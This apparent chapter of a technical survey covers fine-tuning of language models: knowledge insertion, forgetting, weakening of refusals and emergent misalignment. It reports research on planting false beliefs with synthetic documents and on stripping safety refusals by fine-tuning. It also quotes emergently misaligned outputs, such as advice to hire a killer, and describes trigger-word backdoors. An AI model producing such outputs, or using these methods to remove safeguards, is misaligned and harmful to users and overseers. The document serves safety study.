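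Probes ordered about 83% of pairs of chat messages correctly, and nearly all pairs of textbook summaries. Classifiers based only on word counts did at least as well, so the clues to the order were ordinary features of vocabulary and style. The models made little use of these clues in their own answers, and in 14 of 18 comparisons the post-trained model did worse than its base model on the same prompt. On textbook summaries, the larger of two Gemma models scored 88% before post-training and 68% after. On newspaper articles, Qwen3 fell from 40% to 24%.

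The average drop in d′ was 0.34, enough to take a model from 50% to about 41%. There was still an average drop when Laubrock reworded the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings. The percentages describe how strongly the models leaned toward an answer, but in most cases the models gave the same one-word answer to almost every text, so a user would have noticed little difference.

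Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could separate true statements from false ones in every base model, but the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a Swiss model, ordered only 71% and 27% of the pairs correctly. After SFT, these figures rose to 99% and 100%. Two other base models already ordered every pair correctly.

Both kinds of change began well before the final layers. Apertus has 32 layers, and on the textbook summaries its base model ordered 62% of pairs correctly and its SFT version 49%. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT version scored 66%, while the reverse combination scored 36%. The higher score came with the base model's first 8 layers, which suggests that SFT changed more than the last steps before the answer. Both scores fall outside the range of the two original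 models, so the hybrids are uncertain evidence. For the negated statements, stitching suggested that the change was in the middle layers.

Patching gave the best evidence about readout. The test swapped states between the base and SFT models halfway through the network. Swapping the states at the text's positions changed nothing, but swapping those at the later positions, which hold the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the whole difference between the models. So by that depth, the two models had equivalent representations of the text and differed in how they used it at the later positions.

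Fine-tuning had sometimes changed the representation in lower layers as well. For the authorship task, the text positions carried up to about half of the difference in Apertus, and somewhat more in one direction of the swap, but none of it in OLMo 2. The pattern was reversed for negated statements, where the states of the statement alone transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12 in OLMo 2, compared with at most 23% in Apertus. The main result is therefore a change of readout, but it does not hold for every model and task.

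To find out why training improved one judgement and damaged another, Laubrock searched the SFT data of both models. He found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. To test whether the examples determined whether a judgement got better or worse, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgements of German news articles. He gave some copies correct labels and others random ones.

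| Texts in the test | Pairs ordered correctly after random labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other news from the same sources | 54% | Over 99% |
| Local newspaper articles | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 51% | 84% |
| Chat messages | 44% | 34% |

Fine-tuning on correctly labeled examples made the model better at recognizing AI-written text in three kinds of writing and worse in the fourth, chat messages. Probes gave almost the same results as before, including on the chats, so the model's representation of the texts had barely changed. The features that mark AI-written news tend to indicate human writing in chats. A probe trained on the base model's representations of news also got the chats backwards, and its scores on individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models fine-tuned on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for random labels. Fine-tuning apparently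 led the model to base its answers on a signal the base model already contained, and the model also used that signal in chats, where it was misleading.

A small set of examples can therefore redirect a readout, but the official training may have gone wrong for a different reason. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the released model's decline, but that experiment used only about 2% of the official conversations, and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

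### Which senses of "superficial" hold up

The hypothesis is most convincing as a claim about information. For several useful tasks, a pretrained model needs only a few hundred bytes of guidance to score well, and without pretraining, no amount of guidance that researchers tried produced similar scores. This evidence applies to good scores on tasks that pretraining covers well. It is weaker evidence about the highest scores, or about the long RL runs behind current reasoning models, whose contribution nobody has yet measured in bits. In an experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a model learned to merge several steps into one, which suggests that RL can sometimes add a method that the starting model practically never used.

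Fine-tuning teaches more than style. Models learn the format from about a hundred examples, but their accuracy on mathematics keeps rising with more, and the yes-or-no judgements that Laubrock studied leave no room for style. The changes inside the model can begin in the early layers, far from the output, and they sometimes alter how the model represents the text as well as how it uses that representation to produce its output.

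Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior substantially even though much of the base model survives. Two thousand examples were enough to make a model nearly perfect on one kind of text and worse than chance on another, with the underlying information intact in both cases. A wrong answer from a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and a refusal is weak evidence that training has removed an ability.

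## New facts and the loss of old abilities

LIMA learned to answer like an assistant from 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. Teaching a model one new fact can take more text than that, and the training can damage knowledge the model already had.

### Why a fact is harder to teach than a style

Fine-tuning teaches a style more easily than a new fact, partly because the style recurs in every example. If 1,000 examples all give direct, polite answers, every gradient step pushes the model towards directness and politeness. The name of a company's founder may appear in only one of those examples, so the model trains on it only once per pass through the data. Most styles, unlike the new fact, also appear in the pretraining data.

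A model also has to be able to recall a fact however a user asks for it. Training on one question raises the probability of the answer after that question, but not necessarily after a differently worded one. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) studied this with artificial biographies of 100,000 people. Models that had memorized the biographies could not reliably answer questions about them after instruction fine-tuning, unless the pretraining text had stated the facts in varied ways. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that models store facts partly by task format, so a model may recall a fact in one kind of task but not in another.

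### What unknown facts do to known ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how learning new facts affects the rest of a model's knowledge. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, as was the case for 36% of the questions.

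They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, for up to 50 passes. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown examples had reduced its accuracy on new questions.

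The table gives results for models trained on only one class of fact. The last two columns cover test questions for which the base model's most likely answer had always been correct.

| Base model's answers to the training questions | All test questions, at the peak | All, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, at the peak | Well-known, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
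| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training did little harm when the model could already give the facts correctly, so the number of passes over the data can't by itself explain the losses in the last row. The best training examples were facts that the model gave correctly only some of the time, probably because they trained it to retrieve such facts more reliably.

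Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted accuracy on new questions well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of those examples, the last term lowers predicted accuracy by 4.15 points. With such a set, measured accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% by the end of training. The same pattern appeared on kinds of question missing from the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming founders.

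Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers its own knowledge doesn't support. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), points to another, compatible cause, which is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the late drop in accuracy. At its peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for ordinary training, but the share of wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. The experiment used one model and very short answers, so the effects may differ in size for an assistant that writes several paragraphs.

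### Inserting a fact with thousands of documents

Gekhman and colleagues gave the model one question and answer per fact. In a newer method, synthetic document fine-tuning, another model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treat the fact as true. Developers then train the original model on these documents with the ordinary text-prediction loss.

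In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used this method to insert 24 false facts, one at a time, into a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. The full training set for each fact had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, but the model typically began to answer in line with the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

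The researchers also tested whether the model used the false fact without being asked about it. A model trained on the cake fact applied it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept to the fact when told that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the fact for four turns. Putting the fact in the prompt instead also affected the model's work on related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. The variety of the training documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on answers to indirect ones.

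How well models learned a false fact depended on how plausible it was. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. For plausible facts, a few thousand documents repeated many times worked as well as 40,000 different ones. For one very implausible fact, using the smaller set lowered the success rate from 80% to 50%.

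Uncontroversial facts may not need millions of tokens, since these facts had to override what the model had already learned. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled, with only 24 short examples each. Some models saw the same statement repeatedly in two formats, and others saw rewordings, questions and consequences. The models trained on repetition often stated the fact without answering the question. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted any answer containing the fact than when they required the right conclusion. With varied examples, this gap was only 3 to 4 points, while eight times as much repetition didn't help.

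Adding knowledge on a large scale still takes a lot of training. *AFCS* (2026) continued the training of two models on 20 billion tokens of synthetic factual text. On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 3.6% to 5.6% for the model with 7 billion weights and from 5.9% to 9.1% for the one with 32 billion. On PopQA, another factual test, the gains were 6.7 and 8.1 points. These scores don't distinguish facts the text left out from facts the models failed to learn.

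The usual alternative to training a model on new facts is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that accuracy from training on earlier kinds of synthetic data levelled off 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms. Training on up to 700 million tokens of both synthetic questions and synthetic documents beat retrieval by 2.6%.

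Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined the prompt with fine-tuning. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. The model learned to treat the marked text as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts absent from training, it acted on the marked fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The method probably works because it turns the problem back into one of style. Every example teaches the same habit of accepting the marked fact, and the prompt supplies the fact itself. When challenged, the model abandoned the false facts more easily than models trained on a single fact did.

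### How training on new data damages old abilities

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during later training catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, but the training program computes the gradient only from the new data. A step that improves the new task may therefore make an old one worse without raising the training loss.

Training on new data can damage an old ability even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts with weights (1, 0), so it correctly outputs 1 for an old input (1, 0). The new data has one input, (1, 1), whose correct output is 0. The model outputs 1, and the gradient of the squared error is the same for both weights. Training therefore lowers them equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5), where the new output is correct but the old input now gives 0.5. Weights of (1, −1)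 would give the correct output for both inputs, but the loss doesn't include the old input, so training doesn't favor them over (0.5, −0.5).

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a related problem in image classifiers. They gave a pretrained network a new output layer with random weights, then trained either the whole network or only that layer. Averaged over ten datasets, training the whole network gave higher accuracy on images like the training data (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on images of a different kind (59% against 66%).

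In the paper's simplified linear model, the gradient for the feature layer is a multiple of the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes the features for inputs like those and leaves them unchanged in all other directions. Meanwhile, the output layer adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones that other inputs rely on. Training the output layer first, then the whole network, reduced this distortion. Accuracy was 10% better than with full fine-tuning on the unfamiliar images and 1% better on the familiar ones. An assistant normally keeps its output layer from pretraining, so this remedy matters less for language models, but their features can still change unevenly.

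The abilities a language model loses in fine-tuning depend on the task it is trained on. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining on 6,000 examples of one task at a time. Models trained to classify text scored 61.4% lower on writing tasks, such as summarizing, than copies without fine-tuning, while training on writing tasks left classification scores unchanged. This held at every stage of pretraining tested. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the base model classified at chance level, so its score had little room to fall. Training on one set of paraphrase questions also made the model worse on other paraphrase sets, whereas training on one set of logical inference questions made it better on other inference sets.

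O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting by teaching a model twenty facts in sequence and then asking about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned every fact by repetition, and 46% when it had learned from varied examples. In a second experiment, they taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied the teaching method separately for each step.

| How the model learned the first fact | Retained after ten repeated facts | Retained after ten varied facts |
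|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the later facts made a large difference, but how it learned the first fact did not clearly matter. Repetition also moved the weights further, which may explain part of the effect.

Much of the lost knowledge was probably still stored in the model, which could no longer retrieve it. When a model could no longer use a fact taught by repetition to answer any test question, the statement of the fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers about such facts contained material from a fact taught later. Small models studied by Jain and colleagues had also recovered apparently lost abilities after a few steps of retraining.

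### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually damages old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method and no KL penalty in RL. When the models scored equally on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs.

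The proposed reason is that a task usually has many right answers, and RL favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose a model has to say whether a pictured digit is even, and any even digit counts as "yes". When the digit is even, the model starts with a probability of 0.6 on "4", 0.2 on "8" and 0.2 on odd digits. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives 0.75 on "4" and 0.25 on "8", at a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting model. If the SFT examples always use "8", the model has to move to a probability of 1 on "8", which is also always right but has a divergence of 1.61.

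Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network for this digit task and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58% of it. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When the researchers used SFT with the correct labels closest to what the network already produced, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. On science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full RL. Where the answers come from therefore seems to matter more than whether training uses rewards or negative examples.

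Later studies mostly confirm that RL forgets less, but some give reason to doubt that divergence explains why. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT forgot more and moved further from the base model than RL. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared divergence with forgetting across several ways of teaching models new knowledge. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation rested on only six models, so the evidence is weak, but it is enough to doubt that more divergence always means more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, RL preserved more of the attention heads' original functions and learned the new task more slowly.

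Forgetting also depends on how closely the examples match the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. After this training, the smaller Qwen model beat the RL models on a hard science test outside its training data.

Even correct examples can cause forgetting through their style alone. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple classifier that can phrase each of two answers in several ways. If the teacher always writes "yes" for one answer but alternates between "no", "nope" and "it isn't" for the other, SFT copies the preference and concentrates score on "yes", which can then outscore each of the three negative phrases even when the correct answer is negative. RL rewards all correct phrases equally, so a model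 that starts with no preference among them never acquires one. The proof covers a limited period of training and assumes exact RL gradients, which real training only estimates from samples.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to mix old data in with the new. In the two-weight example, adding the old input to the loss leaves (1, −1) as the only solution. Slocum and colleagues trained on one ordinary web document for every synthetic one, partly to stop the model from bringing up the inserted fact in unrelated conversations. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that mixing in pretraining data was critical for adding knowledge at scale. However, an equal mixture doubles the amount of training and protects only what the old data covers.

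Smaller updates also help, but the model learns less. A low learning rate requires more training steps, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, early stopping ended training before the model had learned most of the new facts. The KL penalty described earlier limits changes to the model's outputs directly, but it also discourages any new answer to which the reference model assigns a low probability, which includes most new facts.

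LoRA restricts which changes to the weights are possible. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the comparison described earlier, found that it reduces both learning and forgetting. A very small adapter can still insert a fact if training lasts long enough. Slocum and colleagues got good results at rank 1, but needed ten passes through the documents where rank 64 needed one. LoRA doesn't guarantee retention, since the model that kept only 1% of its earlier facts had learned all of them through rank-16 adapters. O'Neill and colleagues also tried a variant that pushes each new adapter to respond to different directions from the earlier ones. It reduced overlap between adapters, but accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with it and 44.4% without, a difference too small to establish a benefit.

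A more basic limit of training on the model's own answers is that RL can't reward a fact the model never writes. Gekhman and colleagues counted a fact as unknown if it had not appeared in 170 attempts. Distillation avoids this limit because the copy of the model that supplies the target probabilities is given the fact. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model distilled on its own answers retained 27 to 31% of earlier facts, compared with 13% when it was distilled on answers the copy had written. Ordinary SFT on varied examples retained 46%, so using the model's own answers doesn't always give the best retention.

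Standard tests can miss some of the damage. Sutradhar and Roger's models scored about the same as the original on three general benchmarks, but those trained on documents about a single fact had become worse at telling real places and substances from invented ones. O'Neill and colleagues found a broader decline after repeatedly fine-tuning a model to teach it twenty facts with varied examples. Its accuracy on 100 general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. It also became worse at using new facts supplied in its prompt, which is the main alternative to fine-tuning, with accuracy falling from 83.3% to 73.9%.

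## Fine-tuning toward harmful and beneficial behaviour

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from training, and later training can weaken it, just as it can weaken other abilities. Gradient updates work the same way whatever the examples contain, so fine-tuning can make a model more harmful or more beneficial. Researchers have done both, and in each case the model's behaviour also changed on subjects well outside the training data.

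### How further training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little further training could remove most of the refusals that Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned, even though the original safety training used far more data. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless instruction data also weakened the refusals, though less. A school that adapted a chatbot for its pupils could therefore make it less safe without intending to or noticing.

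Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training acts mainly on the first words of an answer. The chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also measured the KL divergence between chat models and their base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had changed little beyond the opening.

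A base model can finish a refusal without any safety training, because its pretraining data contains many refusals. In one experiment, starting a base model's answer with a refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama-2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore score well by teaching a model only to begin with a refusal. The usual training doesn't teach it to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse, and a model in RL that refuses from the first word rarely writes a harmful opening that the reward could penalize. Later fine-tuning can undo the refusals by changing a few probabilities at the start of the answer.

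A model that refuses less might also have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned these models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 new models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused nearly all of these cases. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions rarely weakened refusals, although mathematics did so in one OLMo model.

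Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained probes on the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token before the answer, where the model computes its first word, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. Some loss at this position is normal, since a probe for request length also did worse there. But the harmfulness probe followed refusals much more closely, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between the rise in compliance and the remaining separation.

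Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to change the readout but not the representation, as in many of Laubrock's tests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the "routing" from the model's internal states to a refusal. However, Cao and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the signal their probes found to decide whether to refuse.

### How well defences hold

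If refusal training is too shallow, developers can try to extend it. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which made its refusals harder to get around by several common methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in a staged order lowered the probability of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

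Other defences work during the later fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes one that largely preserved refusals in models fine-tuned on school mathematics, whereas ordinary LoRA substantially weakened them. This helps a company that wants to keep the refusals, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove the refusals. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build in any protection against this before release.

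To make a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) alternates between simulating such fine-tuning and training the model to stay safe under the resulting change in its weights. In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the benefit depended heavily on the data used for the later harmful training. In the best case, 18.2% of the model's answers were harmful after that training, compared with 56.0% for a model given ordinary safety training. In the worst case, the shares were 71.4% and 76.1%.

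*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest independent test, tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. It counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on an academic test by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one modification produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team then applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of tests while keeping the model useful. One defence lowered a model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's academic score before any attack from 0.45 to about 0.18.

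Defences did better against weaker attacks. After the team tuned one defence for a particular model, a limited attack reached a harmfulness score of 0.07 instead of 0.56. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. Current defences can therefore make refusals harder to remove, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on the refusals surviving. A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service can also screen the training data and test the resulting model.

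### The emergent misalignment experiment

A model without refusals does harmful things when a user asks for them. The models in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave harmful answers to people who had not asked for anything harmful. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

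Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each example answer was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world or what a bored person should try. Another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones.

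The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was tired of their husband hire a killer. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The fine-tuned models also did worse on tests of truthfulness and of ethical choices in social situations.

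Three comparisons narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no mention of the flaws | Harmful answers to unrelated questions, though the model usually still refuses explicitly harmful requests |
| Secure code for similar requests | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
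| Compliance with harmful requests | The model complies with harmful requests, without the same broad misalignment |

The secure-code models show that training on code alone doesn't cause the effect. In the teaching version, the example answers were identical and only the requests had changed, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the examples is what matters. The last comparison shows that emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals, so a test for one can miss the other. The researchers also trained models that were misaligned only when a certain word appeared in the prompt, and a test without that word would have missed the misalignment.

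Insecure code is one of several kinds of data that have this effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts from outside those fields. Betley and colleagues even produced the effect with number sequences. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue the sequences. The results often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences, and this copy gave misaligned answers to the open questions. Sequences written without the instruction, or by a model told to be helpful, had almost no effect.

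### Answer format and base models

The model trained on numbers was most misaligned when the researchers phrased the questions like its training examples. Similarly, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in JSON, a data format used by programmers, or as text inside Python code. The Python format also raised the rate in models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only in ordinary conversation could therefore miss a problem that appears when the model does the kind of work it was trained for.

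The team tested whether the effect depends on earlier post-training. A model might, for instance, have to learn what a good assistant is before it can become a bad one. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 32 billion weights, but it then answered every question with code. So they placed each question inside a small web program for the model to complete, and removed answers whose only fault was insecure code.

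The base model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and the one fine-tuned on secure code did not. Its rate of misaligned answers was higher than the post-trained version's under the same conditions, although the researchers warn that insecure code and a harmful message are hard to tell apart in this format. The result still shows that emergent misalignment doesn't require post-training, so whatever makes it possible must already be present after pretraining.

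### Whether stopping early helps

If a model learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later, a developer could stop training in between. Betley and colleagues looked for such a gap by testing the post-trained Qwen model every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in models trained on insecure code, but levelled off or fell in models trained on secure code. The two groups' coding had begun to differ before that point, but the insecure-code models continued to improve at writing insecure code long afterwards. The researchers concluded that simply stopping training early was unlikely to solve the problem.

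Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) disagree in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last saved copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. These copies had learned 93% of the coding task on average. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance.

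Early stopping was much less useful when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the task, and none could be stopped early enough to avoid misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. This result partly depends on how misalignment was defined, since the test included questions about human safety, which is close to the subject of the training data.

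The two studies also used different standards. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a copy as safe if they found no statistically significant harm, so a copy could pass despite a small change. Betley and colleagues measured log-probabilities, which can shift before any harmful answer appears. Both can therefore be right. A developer can often avoid most of the visible misalignment by training less, at least when the task is far removed from giving harmful advice, but the model's tendencies may still have changed.

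### What the percentages measure

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The larger figure shows that the effect can be strong, but it isn't an estimate of how often a user would encounter it.

Even a low rate can be hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences about art or toilet humour, and asked the same eight questions. The judge rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers as misaligned, about the same as another study found after training on insecure code. Harmless data may cause some misalignment, or the test may misclassify odd answers as harmful. Nearly a quarter of all answers were incoherent after training on the art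 data, so the training had also damaged the model in other ways.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test to separate these possibilities. It has 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and it excludes prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning. For each behaviour, the score compares the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

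Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change in each model's behaviour, from 0 for no change to 1 for a model that now always behaves badly. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which also lost some general ability, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B (0.079), were the least affected, though the team suspects that its version of LoRA had little effect on Qwen's unusual design.

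The formula can make a change look large when a behaviour was already common. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception, but the models' deception rates started between 46% and 70%, so that score means a rise of 13 to 23 percentage points.

Scores on the original eight questions were a good measure of the total amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the new test's average, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of zero on the original questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18.

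The larger test also showed no clear link between a model's size and its score, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the largest model in the larger test had 70 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends mostly on models with more than 200 billion.

### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

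If training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model worse in general, training on good behaviour might make it better in general. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI in June 2026, tests this idea. The team chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write difficult conversations, spanning 12 fields, that called for these traits. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it is real. A good answer withdraws the claim and offers only evidence that the user can check.

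The team trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of RL computation. One used OpenAI's standard mixture of RL tasks. In the other, the new conversations replaced 5% of that mixture, and the reward depended on how well the answer showed the intended trait. On further conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406.

The second model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered subjects such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant. The model improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user data, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points, so the 9.1-point figure may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

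Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two further models to test how far the effects of the training carried over to other subjects. One was trained without any conversations about health or science and still improved on health evaluations. The other was trained on beneficial behaviour in health alone. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and scored an average of 11.3 points higher across all 19. On a programming task that was impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on an evaluation based on Betley and colleagues' work rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, a difference that could be due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the transfer from health initially surprised them, and compare it to the earlier finding that bad health data causes broad misalignment.

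To test whether the gains came from the conversations or the reward, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven, so the gains depended on rewarding those traits.

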